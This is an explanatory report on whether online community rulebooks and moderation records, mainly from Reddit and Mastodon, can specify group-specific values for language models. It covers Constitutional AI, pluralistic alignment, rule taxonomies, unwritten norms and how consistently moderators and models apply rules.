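# Online Community Rules as a Source of Group-Specific Values for Language Models

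## What does it mean to take a model's values from a community's rules?

The written rules an online community posts for its members are one possible source of values for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer who wanted a model to serve a particular group could treat that group's rules, along with records of how its moderators enforce them, as evidence of what the group finds acceptable. The developer would then have to state what the model should treat as good or acceptable conduct in a form that can steer its training or behaviour, a problem called value specification.

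A language model first learns to predict text from huge collections of human writing, which include abuse and dangerous advice. Developers therefore train it further to prefer some answers over others, and this requires some standard for judging answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the company Anthropic, observes that developers "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles" for a general system, even if the principles stay hidden.

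Hidden principles usually come from preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the preference model, to give every answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores mean even odds and a two-point lead for A means about an 88 per cent chance that people prefer it. Finally, developers adjust the chatbot by trial and error until its answers earn higher scores. The principles are only implicit in tens of thousands of labels, and as Bai and colleagues pointed out, nobody can feasibly summarise their combined effect.

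A preference model of this kind also gives each answer one score, whoever is asking. If half the workers like blunt answers and half like gentle ones, the two styles get the same score, which doesn't show that the workers were split. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that fitting a model to the "average" preference treats human variation as noise. They compared models' answers to survey questions before and after tuning, measuring how far the distribution of answers was from that of real respondents. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distance between Google's Gemma 7B and American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after tuning, and nearly all the other pairs moved in the same direction. Those models are old now, and multiple-choice surveys capture only part of what people value, so the result is a reason to suspect the same problem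 in current systems but doesn't establish it.

Most people on the other side of this argument want some common standard. Sorensen and colleagues, for example, accept limits on customisation and would let a developer refuse to steer a model towards hate speech. The two sides disagree about how much should be open to customisation within such limits, and who should decide that.

### Three ways to serve people who disagree

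Pluralistic alignment means making models serve people whose values differ. Sorensen and colleagues divided it into three forms, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses them. An example prompt is "Is it all right to make fun of a stranger's haircut online?"

- **Overton pluralism** means showing the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political scientists' term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. The model would answer that many people find such jokes unkind, that others think them harmless if the stranger invited them, and that some would leave appearance alone in any case.
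- **Steerable pluralism** means adopting a view that somebody has chosen. If the user asks for the view of a forum where people post photographs in order to be mocked, the model answers yes. For a bereavement support group it answers no.
- **Distributional pluralism** means matching a population's spread of views. If 70 per cent of the population would answer no, the model answers no in about 70 runs out of 100.

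All three forms require someone to make a difficult choice. For the Overton form, someone has to decide which views are "reasonable", and a poor decision gives unfounded views the same space as credible ones. Steering requires choosing a group, and a broadly defined group can reduce its members to a stereotype. The distributional form needs a reference population, and it reproduces harmful opinions as often as that population holds them.

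A rulebook is most relevant to the steerable form, since it sets out one group's standard and omits the alternatives. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) places an organisation's written policy in the same category. Text other than rules can serve a similar purpose. In the system from *Modular Pluralism* (2024), small models, each trained on one community's writing, draft comments for a larger model to use. The developer there infers a community's outlook from how its members write, whereas with a rulebook somebody in the community has already put part of that outlook into words.

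### Training a model on written principles

The best-known way to train on such words is Constitutional AI. A constitution here is a written list of principles used to train or instruct a language model. In Constitutional AI, a model uses those principles to criticise, revise and compare answers. Bai and colleagues started with a model that was helpful to anyone, including people with bad intentions, and wrote 16 principles to make it less harmful without human labels for harm.

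The first stage is critique and revision. In the researchers' example, a user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. With a fixed instruction, they ask the model to identify ways its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it criticises the answer on privacy and legal grounds. They then ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against getting into the wifi. They ran four such rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. They then trained a fresh copy of the underlying model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones to keep it useful. The first revision removed most of the harm, and the rewritten answers were generally better even though the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated.

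In the second stage, the newly trained model generates two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and one principle. Under one such principle, the better answer is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model assigns each answer a probability, say 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and these probabilities replace a crowdworker's label. Preference tuning then proceeds as before, with machine labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both. When it was trained too long, though, its answers became preachy and began to include reassurances that users were "valid, valued, and cared for".

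The principle is the part most relevant to communities, because it is a plain English sentence that a developer can replace. Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc, and wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work and adapt the principles to where a model is used. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) involved more people by having about a thousand Americans contribute to a constitution. Community rulebooks could help developers adapt principles to each setting, because people in thousands of communities have already written down what they expect of each other.

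### How a subreddit governs itself

Most of the research on such rulebooks concerns Reddit, a discussion site with more than 130 million daily visitors, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). The site is divided into topic-based communities called subreddits. Each has its own volunteer moderators, and the busier ones usually have their own rules. *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) describes three layers of formal rules. The company's user agreement and content policy bind everyone. "Reddiquette" is a site-wide statement of good manners that users wrote. The third layer is the local rules, which a subreddit's moderators set and enforce by removing posts and banning users.

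Reddit's site-wide rules ban harassment and threats of violence in every subreddit. They also require users to "abide by community rules", so the company backs whatever rules the moderators have written. The company can also overrule a subreddit, and in 2015 it closed five of them for harassing people.

Reddit moderators have long used Automod, a filter that catches particular words or patterns. In August 2026 Reddit widened access to Rules Hub, which takes over much of Automod's work and uses a language model to check posts against the intent of a rule. Moderators still write the rules and decide whether the tool sends a suspected violation to a queue or removes it automatically, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). They can also test a rule on old posts before turning it on.

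A community's rules can differ greatly from ordinary manners. On the subreddit r/RoastMe, people post photographs of themselves so that strangers will insult them. According to *Quid rides?* (Dynel and Poppi, 2019), the person in the picture must be an adult and must display the subreddit's name as a sign of consent, and the people writing the insults must aim to amuse, without "hating" or "bullying". When an 18-year-old mentioned running a podcast, someone replied, "You have a face for podcasts." This was a good contribution in that setting, and the regulars built on it.

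Moderators of r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, would almost certainly remove the podcast joke if it were aimed at another member. Rule 2 there is "Don't be rude or hostile to other users", and the guidelines reproduced in *Venire* (2024), a paper about a tool for moderators, give "You're an idiot" as an example of a breach. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about civility rules in general, using r/RoastMe as an example of a community that invites what most others forbid.

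The values of r/ChangeMyView and r/RoastMe are more specific than "polite" and "rude". Rule 2 of r/ChangeMyView does not cover insults to public figures or broadly offensive opinions, because changing offensive opinions is part of the subreddit's purpose. In *At Least the Pizzas You Make Are Hot*, Kasunic and Kaufman (2018) interviewed sixteen r/RoastMe participants and found that those writing insults relied heavily on imagining the target's point of view. Some participants still worried about emotional harm. A model that learned only "insults are allowed here" would miss most of what makes r/RoastMe work.

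### Judging posts and behaving well

A developer could use a rulebook like r/ChangeMyView's in three ways. It can serve as instructions in the model's input, as in Rules Hub. Rule changes then take effect immediately, but the results depend on the model interpreting the wording correctly each time. It can also supply training principles, taking the place of those Bai and colleagues used. The rules then shape the model's behavior even when they aren't in its input, but the developer has to retrain the model whenever the community rewrites them. Or the developer can use the rulebook to test the model without changing it, by measuring how well its decisions agree with those of the community's moderators, as PluRule does.

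Judging members' posts by a community's rules is also a different task from behaving as the community would want. A model that moderates r/RoastMe has to check the photograph for the sign of consent and tell a joke from bullying, while a model that takes part has to write something the person in the photograph will laugh at. A system could do the first task perfectly and still be very bad at the second. Some rules, such as the one about the age of people in photographs, have almost no bearing on how a model should write. Others set only a minimum, so a vague, dull reply on r/ChangeMyView can follow the rule against hostility without changing anyone's view.

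The two tasks do overlap in Constitutional AI, which uses verdicts on answers to train the model's conduct. But those verdicts compare two of the model's own drafts, which may both follow the rules, whereas a moderator decides whether one member's post stays up. A good record of verdicts also doesn't prove that a model has adopted the values behind them. *Whose Alignment?* found that, in one of the domains it examined, models with very different scores for following an organisation's decision process had similar accuracy in their outputs.

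### Why rulebooks appeal, and where they may fail

Rulebooks have practical advantages over surveys and hired labellers. They already exist in large numbers, and anyone can read them. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities for *Reddit Rules and Rulers*. Rules can also be very specific. The subreddit for Santa Monica, California forbids calling people paid shills merely because they disagree with you, a norm that a general questionnaire about values would be very unlikely to uncover.

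Moderators have also applied a community's rules to real cases. The moderation record stores their removals, approvals, stated reasons and comments. An earlier decision from that record can serve as a precedent, which is shown to a person or a model as a guide to a new case. So a developer has both the rule and some evidence of what its authors meant.

One of four doubts about this approach is that a community may enforce norms that nobody wrote down. Researchers distinguish macro norms, which moderators enforce in nearly all communities, from meso norms, enforced in some, and micro norms, specific to single communities. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) derived eight macro norms from 2.8 million removed comments in 100 subreddits, rather than from the written rules. One of the eight prohibits verbal attacks on Reddit or particular subreddits, often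 made by members unhappy with moderation, and is not an obvious candidate for a model's constitution.

Another worry is that two moderators may read the same rule differently, which would give a model trained on their decisions contradictory examples. *The Gray Area* (2026) found that two or more moderators, human or automated, took conflicting actions in one in seven moderation cases across 24 subreddits.

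Taking values from rules also raises a question of legitimacy, because moderators write the rules and members may disagree with them. Votes, replies and whether a post survives are another source of evidence about what a community approves of, though a majority's approval can outweigh a minority's views. Huang and colleagues dealt with that problem by ranking statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated chances that a member of each opinion group agrees. If those chances are 0.9 and 0.2 for two groups, the statement scores only 0.18, however large the first group is. A rulebook includes no such measure. When the moderators of r/opensource barred AI projects in October 2026, they also added rules that shut out solo maintainers and people who do not write in English, as Zorz (2026) reported in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*.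 The new rules are a clear record of what the moderators decided, but much weaker evidence of what the people they excluded would have wanted.

The same episode illustrates the doubt about change. A community's values can shift over time, which is called value drift, and either its rules or a model trained on them can fall behind. A model trained on r/opensource's rules from before the ban would still accept projects that the moderators now remove.

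## What do community rulebooks say, and what do they leave out?

Many communities have no written rules. For the first large classification of subreddit rules, Fiesler and colleagues picked 1,000 subreddits at random from about 10,000 of the most active and found written rules in 523 of them. They also trained a text classifier to look for rules in the descriptions of 100,000 subreddits, and found some in about a quarter. Most of the subreddits without rules were probably quiet, since more active subreddits were more likely to have them. Only 6 per cent of the subreddits that seemed to be for small groups of friends had any rules.

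The researchers sorted all 3,789 rules from the 523 subreddits into 24 overlapping types. Nearly three-quarters were about what people may post or how they may behave, 14 per cent were about formatting, and 21 per cent mentioned enforcement or the consequences of breaking a rule. Some were too specific for any type to describe well, such as r/otterable's "Your post must contain otters." A subreddit's subject was a better guide to its rules than its size. For example, 85 per cent of art subreddits had a formatting rule and 67 per cent of politics subreddits had a rule about hate speech, though the sample included only 17 politics subreddits.

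The figures for the 100,000 subreddits are less reliable. Among subreddits with rules, the hand count found a rule against harassment in 24 per cent, while the classifier found one in under 3 per cent. The larger set includes quieter subreddits, but that seems unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

Leibmann and colleagues used a much better classifier, the language model GPT-4o. They recovered the rules of 5,225 English-language subreddits between April 2018 and December 2023 from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These subreddits accounted for about two-thirds of all activity on Reddit. GPT-4o labelled each of the 67,545 unique rules by tone (whether it tells people what to do or what not to do), target (the content of posts, their format, or the people posting) and topic. Its agreement with human labels was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and two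 human labellers agreed with each other at 0.83.

| What the rule is about | Share of communities with at least one |
|---|---|
| Content of posts | 90% |
| Spam, low-quality or off-topic material | 75% |
| Respect for others | 72% |
| Format of posts | 44% |
| Advertising, self-promotion and selling | 43% |
| Who may take part | 21% |
| Politics and other divisive subjects | 20% |

The rows overlap, because "no off-topic posts" counts under both of the first two. The median community had seven rules, and 95 per cent had between two and 14. Communities with fewer than ten posts and comments a day averaged about four rules, while those with more than 10,000 averaged about nine.

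Most of the rules are prohibitions. Leibmann and colleagues counted 40,448 prohibitions and 17,621 positive instructions. This limits the rules' use in preference tuning, because a rule against personal attacks can't help to choose between a patient answer and a lazy one if neither contains an attack. Positive instructions would help more, but they outnumbered prohibitions in only two categories, post format and peer engagement (commenting, voting and reporting). A developer can learn almost nothing about what a community values in an answer from a rule such as "Post titles must be descriptive."

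### Rulebooks outside Reddit

Mastodon is a social network of independently run servers, whose administrators set their own rules and decide which other servers to connect to. In *Federating Governance*, Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026) collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers, about four per server. They translated the third of the rules that were not in English, then used a language model to sort the rules by topic. The model matched human labels 76 per cent of the time.

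Hate speech made up 18 per cent of the topic labels, harassment 12 per cent and illegal content 10 per cent. (The paper presents these as shares of servers, but the full column adds up to exactly 100, so they are almost certainly shares of labels.) Rules about staying on topic made up less than 2 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent of the Reddit rules that Fiesler and colleagues read. The difference makes sense, since people join a subreddit to discuss its subject but use a Mastodon server to talk about anything they like. As on Reddit, larger communities had longer rulebooks, with 34 per cent more rules and 53 per cent more words for each tenfold increase in users. Their rules were also harder to read.

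The rulebooks were very similar, which is the more important finding for value specification. When Muralidharan and colleagues grouped servers by theme and compared the groups' mixes of rule types, more than 80 per cent of the comparisons scored above 0.92, where 1 means an identical mix. They compared rule types, not wording, so two servers with a rule on hate speech could still define it very differently. Servers also differ a great deal on sexual material. According to *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024), some ban it, some allow it behind a content warning, and others are devoted entirely to it.

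Copying accounts for some of the similarity. Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, interviewed 40 people who run subreddits, fan wikis, or servers on Mastodon and similar networks. Several of the server administrators had taken their rules from mastodon.social, the large server run by Mastodon's creator, and some had copied another server's whole rulebook and never changed it. One said "you might as well go right from the source". They also used familiar rules to show other administrators, who can cut off any server they think is badly run, that somebody was moderating.

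Copied rules are weak evidence of what a particular group values, though an administrator may well have copied them because the members would agree with them. We can't tell from the interviews how common copying is, because Kiene and colleagues deliberately recruited from communities with similar rules. Copying looks rare on Reddit, at least word for word, since only 3 per cent of the rules that Fiesler and colleagues collected by hand appeared in more than one subreddit.

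Wiki rules have a different emphasis because members are writing reference works together. On Fandom, a site that hosts fan-written encyclopedias, many rules concern the accuracy and presentation of articles, although leaders also wrote civility rules for discussion pages and for the Discord servers that many wikis run. One wiki that documents trends and communities bans articles about a contributor's own personal style. One leader told Kiene and colleagues that pages about things that don't exist damage the wiki's reliability. A developer who saw only the rule would learn that articles about personal style are banned, but might miss the broader concern for reliability behind it.

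Rules that look like housekeeping can also leave out the reasons behind them. An administrator of a server for musicians in one city restricted self-promotion because the posts were crowding out conversation, and the server was meant for people to talk to each other. A spam rule would rarely include that reason.

### Sorting one rulebook

A developer using a real rulebook would have to separate the values from the other rules. For example, r/ChangeMyView had ten rules in 2024, five for posts (A to E) and five for comments (1 to 5). The table paraphrases them and marks each as a value that could guide a model's answers, as housekeeping, or as procedure.

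| Rule | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A | Explain the reasons for your view, in at least 500 characters | Value, with a format requirement attached |
| B | Hold the view yourself and be open to changing it | Value |
| C | Sum up the view in the title, after the letters "CMV" | Housekeeping |
| D | Take a side; don't promote yourself, suggest harming a specific person or discuss the subreddit itself | Mostly housekeeping |
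| E | Be available to start replying within three hours | Procedure |
| 1 | In a direct reply to a post, challenge some part of the view or ask a clarifying question | Value |
| 2 | Don't be rude or hostile to other users | Value |
| 3 | Don't accuse people of arguing in bad faith or refusing to change their minds | Value |
| 4 | Award a "delta" to anyone who changes your view, and only then | Procedure |
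| 5 | Contribute something meaningful to the conversation | Value |

On this sorting, six of the ten rules are usable, two are housekeeping and two are procedure. Another reader could reasonably count them differently. Rule D includes a ban on suggesting harm to a specific person, which is clearly a value. Rule 4 is about awarding a symbol, but people who award one are admitting that somebody persuaded them, and a developer might want a model to make the same admission when a user corrects it.

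Of the six usable rules, only B, 1 and 3 are both fairly specific and quite different from a chatbot's usual manners, so only about three of the ten would teach a model something new. Rule 2 adds little because most chatbots are already polite. Rule 5 is too vague to apply without examples of what the moderators consider meaningful. Rule 1 is probably the most distinctive of the ten, but it covers only direct replies to a post, and a model that learned it without that limit would argue in every conversation.

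Most rulebooks would probably contain a smaller share of usable rules than r/ChangeMyView's, because disagreeing well is that community's whole purpose. Leibmann and colleagues labelled 16 per cent of their unique rules as about respect for others. Some 26 per cent concerned spam, low-quality or off-topic material, 11 per cent format and 10 per cent commerce. These labels can overlap and don't show exactly which rules are usable, so they give no exact figure for Reddit as a whole. But they suggest that a developer who collected thousands of rulebooks would spend a lot of time discarding rules.

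### What moderators enforce without writing it down

Removed comments can reveal norms that a community's rulebook leaves out. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, saved Reddit comments as people posted them and checked a day later whether moderators had replaced the text with "[removed]". They discarded replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove the whole conversation below a comment they take down. This left 2.8 million removed comments over ten months from the 100 subreddits with the most removals.

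For each subreddit, the researchers trained a classifier to tell its removed comments from an equal number that stayed up. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers. For example, the r/science classifier predicted whether that subreddit's moderators would have removed a comment that was removed from a basketball subreddit.

A comment counted as evidence of a macro norm if at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted its removal. To find narrower norms, the researchers grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree. This produced six clusters of 3 to 43 subreddits and left four subreddits ungrouped. A comment was evidence of a meso norm if the classifiers in one cluster predicted removal and most of the others did not. The same comparison for the four ungrouped subreddits gave micro norms. Software then sorted the comments in each set by topic, and three people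 read samples from each topic and wrote down the norm the comments seemed to break.

They identified eight macro, 21 meso and 15 micro norms. The macro norms include bans on personal attacks, racist or homophobic abuse, pornographic links and insulting the moderators. At the meso level, a cluster that included r/science and r/AskHistorians removed jokes and personal reactions, and one that included r/worldnews and r/explainlikeimfive removed comments that only said thank you. The largest cluster removed comments for excessive hedging. At the micro level, r/askscience removed half-remembered theories from high school, and r/AskReddit removed comments that cited Wikipedia links as support, although it had no written rule against doing so.

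Chatbots often thank people and hedge, so some of these norms would matter a great deal for a model meant to fit in. But the norms are based on predictions about what moderators would do. The classifiers averaged an F1 score of about 71 per cent at telling removed comments from the rest, a measure that combines missed removals with false alarms. The researchers also couldn't see the conversations around the comments, so they may have missed an obvious reason for removing a thank-you. They could not identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics. The macro norms are better supported because their example comments are plainly abusive. The micro norms are best treated as hypotheses to check with each subreddit's moderators.

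The researchers report that far more of the norms they found were missing from the written rules than appeared there. The gap is probably smallest for macro norms, since 72 per cent of the communities that Leibmann and colleagues studied had a rule about respect. This makes rulebooks less useful as a source of group-specific values. They seem to cover best the conduct that nearly every community expects, which a general-purpose chatbot has already learned, and to be least complete on the habits that distinguish one community from another.

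### What members value

Removals also don't reveal norms that nobody breaks. Moderators tend to add rules after something has gone wrong, as Leibmann and colleagues point out, so a value that members have always respected may appear in neither the rulebook nor the moderation record. To learn those values, someone has to ask the members or look at what they reward.

Weld, Zhang and Althoff asked 212 Reddit users what they valued in their communities for *Making Online Communities 'Better'* (2021), and sorted the answers into nine categories. Quality of content made up roughly half of everything people mentioned. Other categories included participation, community size and the diversity of members. Rulebooks deal with quality mainly by banning the worst material. None of the 17 labels that Leibmann and colleagues used for rules corresponds to size or diversity. A chatbot can't do much about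 a community's size, but the absence of diversity is more serious because it could affect whose experience a model considers when it answers.

*What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) reports a later and larger survey, with 2,769 respondents from 2,151 subreddits, and says that community values are "rarely explicitly stated". *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) criticises the questionnaire behind the nine categories for its limited size and for selection bias, meaning that the people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't.

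Upvotes offer evidence of what community members value without a questionnaire. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) collected 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022. They had a language model name up to three qualities that might explain each comment's success. Humour and being relatable came up in at least three-quarters of the subreddits in both years, and the model listed humour for 42 per cent of the comments. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 77 per cent of the model's labels. None of the rule types in the table above covers humour, and where moderators do address it, they may be trying to keep it out.

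In *The Language of Approval* (2025), Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan estimated which features of a post's language earned it votes, then looked for those features in the rulebooks of five subreddits. Most of the rules covered eligibility, formatting and civility. For instance, r/gtaonline required descriptive titles, and r/DnD asked for at least 400 characters of description with an image. Clear writing substantially raised a post's chances of a high score, but the rulebooks addressed it mainly through rules on titles. Specific numbers and comparisons also helped, but no rulebook mentioned them. Five rulebooks is a very small sample, and a rule telling people to use more numbers would be strange. The audit is better evidence that moderators don't use rulebooks to teach good writing than that they overlooked these features.

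How much a model can learn from a rulebook alone therefore depends heavily on the community. The rules of r/ChangeMyView describe a distinctive way of arguing, and a developer could use them to build a recognisable, if rather stiff, participant. If a Mastodon server copied its rules, they might not distinguish it from other servers. A typical subreddit's rules would probably keep a model from insulting people or advertising to them. But the model could still have a comment removed for saying thank you, and it couldn't learn from the rules that members were hoping for a joke.

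## How consistently do moderators apply their own rules?

If a rulebook leaves too much out, a developer can train a model on past moderation decisions. This works well only if the community's moderators decide similar cases in similar ways. Otherwise the model learns the individual moderators' preferences along with the community's values.

Reddit logs every moderator action, but normally only a subreddit's own moderators can read its log, and only for 90 days. Some subreddits publish their logs by inviting a bot onto the moderation team to repost them publicly. Samory explained in *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (2021) that users started these schemes to make moderators more accountable.

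Alipour and colleagues used five years of these public logs for *The Gray Area*. They kept only approvals and removals, which left 4.3 million actions on about 3.7 million comments in 24 subreddits. People took 56 per cent of the actions and bots took the rest. The researchers ended their dataset on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, to exclude any effect of language models on moderation.

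The 24 subreddits aren't typical of Reddit. They all chose to publish their logs, and many deal with politics or other contentious subjects, such as r/moderatepolitics, r/socialism and r/conspiracy. Each also needed at least 500 disputed cases to be included, which ruled out subreddits whose moderators almost never clashed. The dispute rate for Reddit as a whole may well be lower.

### How often moderators contradict each other

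A case is disputed if different moderators, including bots, took conflicting actions on it. For example, Automod might remove a comment over a single word, one human moderator might restore it, and another might remove it again. A case is not disputed if moderators only reversed their own decisions.

Disputed cases accounted for 578,251 actions, or 13.5 per cent of the total. Alipour and colleagues describe this as one in seven cases, but it is a share of actions, and every disputed case includes at least two actions. There can therefore be at most about 289,000 disputed cases, which is under 8 per cent of the 3.7 million comments, or about one in 13.

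The paper also gives two very different figures for the role of bots: 46 per cent of disputed actions belong to cases with at least one bot, but in 87 per cent of disputes a bot acted first and a person acted last. These could both be true only if disputes without bots averaged more than 25 actions each. More likely, 46 per cent is the share of disputed actions that bots took themselves, since a case in which a bot removes a comment and a person restores it includes one action by each. The 87 per cent figure is the better guide to how disputes arise.

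In 93 per cent of those bot-first disputes, the bot removed the comment and the next action was a person approving it. Only 8 per cent of disputes began and ended with a person, which would be less than 1 per cent of all cases. People may also have disagreed with each other partway through some of the other disputes, but these logs mostly record people correcting bots.

When two moderators contradicted each other, the one who reversed the other's action was on average 51 days more senior. The researchers calculated this from 11,587 pairs of conflicting actions and concluded that experts were correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small gap, given that the 110 Reddit moderators surveyed in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) had been moderating for about five years on average. The reversals could still include many by junior moderators.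 Senior moderators may also prevail because of their rank, and Alipour and colleagues accept that disputes can be partly an exercise of power.

### Which rules moderators argue about

The logs include a usable reason for only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments. The researchers sorted these reasons using the rule types from Fiesler and colleagues, with a few additions, and left out cases where moderators acted on a whole conversation.

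Trolling accounted for almost 10 per cent of disputed cases and 5 per cent of undisputed ones. Brigading, in which a group from one subreddit enters another to sway its discussions, made up 8 per cent of disputed cases and a smaller share of the rest. Hate speech, harassment, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and suicide were also more common among the disputes. Rules about format, links and spam caused few disputes. To decide whether somebody is trolling, a moderator has to guess what they intended, whereas anyone can check the length of a comment.

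Moderators seem to agree most about housekeeping rules, from which a model can learn little about good conduct, and to disagree more about the rules closest to values. This complicates value specification.

However, the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because many disputes about hate speech began with a crude keyword filter. Automod removed a joke about body fat because it contained "europoor", which was on a list of racist terms. A filter for transgender topics caught another comment because "entrenched" contains "tren". A person who restores a comment like these isn't disagreeing with anyone about what counts as hateful.

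### Why the dispute rate is not an error rate

Moderators can only dispute a case if at least two of them look at it, and most cases are handled by one. The logs contain about 1.15 actions per comment. On Reddit, a comment disappears from the moderation queue as soon as somebody acts on it, and some moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey complained that this happened before they had finished. In *Venire*, a moderator of r/ChangeMyView says that colleagues are very rarely aware of each other's decisions. If one moderator makes a bad decision and nobody else looks, the case appears in the log as undisputed.

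The same is true of mistakes by bots. Some political subreddits filtered words such as "idiot", and Automod removed a comment whose author was "scrolling comments like an idiot". People rarely reversed such removals. The comment insulted only its author, but a developer who kept just the undisputed cases would train a model to remove it.

Other features of the logs make disagreement look more common than it is. Many subreddits set Automod to hold suspicious comments until a person has checked them, and in the survey this checking was the most common use of the queue. In these cases, a removal followed by an approval is part of the planned process. Moderators also act on whole conversations, which accounts for almost 40 per cent of the comments in the logs. If one moderator hides a heated thread and another reopens it the next morning, every comment in it can be counted as disputed, even though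 nobody disagreed about any of them. Sometimes two moderators also work on the same item without noticing. Three-quarters of the respondents had experienced this, although most said it was rare or occasional.

The true rate of mistakes could be higher or lower than the dispute rate. The balance between human and bot moderation is probably also changing as Rules Hub takes over from Automod. The new tool should make fewer mistakes like the one about "entrenched". But if moderators let it remove comments automatically, a developer who trains on the resulting record will partly be copying another language model.

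### Asking two moderators the same question

A more direct test of consistency is to give two moderators the same comment and compare their answers. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues did this in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (2023), mainly as a pilot for a survey about how much members agree with moderators. Four of the subreddit's 19 moderators reviewed 134 old comments, two moderators to a comment, and said which rule, if any, each comment broke. They generally saw only comments they hadn't dealt with before.

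*Venire* reports that the two moderators disagreed with each other on 13 per cent of the comments and with the original decision 28 per cent of the time. In a similar test on another large discussion subreddit, the figures were 23 and 26 per cent.

These samples measure the right thing, but they are tiny next to the public logs and may overstate everyday disagreement between moderators. Koshy and colleagues chose comments with varied histories, including some that members had reported and moderators had left up, and the moderators found the survey's layout confusing. On the technology site Slashdot, moderators reviewed one another's decisions and judged 92 per cent of them fair. That figure doesn't contradict the others, because it is easier to call a colleague's decision fair than to reach the same one independently.

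### What inconsistency does to training and testing

A simple model shows why these rates matter. Suppose a team of moderators has a considered view of every case, meaning the decision it would reach after discussion. Suppose also that each recorded decision differs from that view with probability p, independently of the others.

If each moderator independently departs from the team's view with probability p, a perfect model of that view would match a moderator's recorded decisions with probability 1 − p. Two moderators would agree when both followed the view or both departed from it, which has probability (1 − p)² + p² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

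If a moderator's decision departs from the team's view in 10 per cent of cases (p = 0.1), the perfect model scores 90 per cent and two moderators agree 82 per cent of the time. A developer who saw the 90 per cent might spend months trying to fix errors that are in the moderators' record, not in the model. Measured differences between models also shrink. A model that matches the team's view in a share *a* of cases scores a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p, so one that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 74 per cent. That is 16 points below the perfect model's score, although the true gap is 20 points. Any test that treats moderators' decisions as the right answers, as PluRule does, has a ceiling of this kind.

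The formula also gives p from the rate at which two moderators disagree. If they disagree 13 per cent of the time, as on r/ChangeMyView, p is about 0.07 and a perfect model would score 93 per cent. If they disagree 23 per cent of the time, p is about 0.13 and a perfect model would score 87 per cent.

Inconsistent moderation matters less for training, provided the departures from the rules are random. Out of 1,000 similar comments, about 100 would have the wrong label, but the other 900 labels would agree, and a model that learned the general pattern could end up very close to the team's view. Rarely used rules are a bigger problem because there may be too few decisions for the errors to cancel out. Repeated mistakes are worse still, because more data reinforces them. For example, a filter that removes every comment containing "tren" would teach the model the same wrong label each time.

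Real departures are also unlikely to be spread evenly across cases. Suppose p is 0.05 for four-fifths of cases and 0.3 for the rest. The average is still 0.1 and the perfect model scores 90 per cent overall, but it scores 70 per cent on the harder fifth. If trolling and harassment are among those harder cases, a good overall score is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules that matter most.

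### How language models did on disputed cases

Alipour and colleagues tested six language models on 24,000 cases from the logs, half of them disputed. Each model had to approve or remove a comment, given the subreddit's name, description and rules. The researchers treated the last action in the log as the right answer. They averaged the F1 scores for approvals and removals, so random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two were equally common.

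| Type of case | Range of scores across the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, people only | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, at least one bot | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed, people only | 0.39–0.52 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot | 0.38–0.51 |

The models did no better than chance on disputes between people, and not much better on decisions that nobody disputed. They did almost as well on disputes involving bots as on undisputed human decisions, probably because many of the comments in the bot disputes were plainly harmless and a person had already corrected the filter. The low scores in the last row may be partly due to flaws in the record, since the test marks a sensible approval as wrong if nobody checked the filter's removal.

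These models are more than a year old, and most were small even then. The researchers doubt that better models would solve the problem, because they found disputes between people intrinsically harder. To measure difficulty, they trained a classifier on the comments and compared the probability it gave to the recorded decision with and without the comment's text. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability with the text minus that of the probability without it. If half of all decisions are removals and the classifier gives a removal an 80 per cent chance after reading the comment, the score is about 0.7. If it gives a 10 per cent chance, the score is about −2.3, which means the text made the recorded decision seem less likely. One cheerful comment about "buying in my downtime at work" scored −2.4, because a moderator had removed it for no reason apparent in the text.

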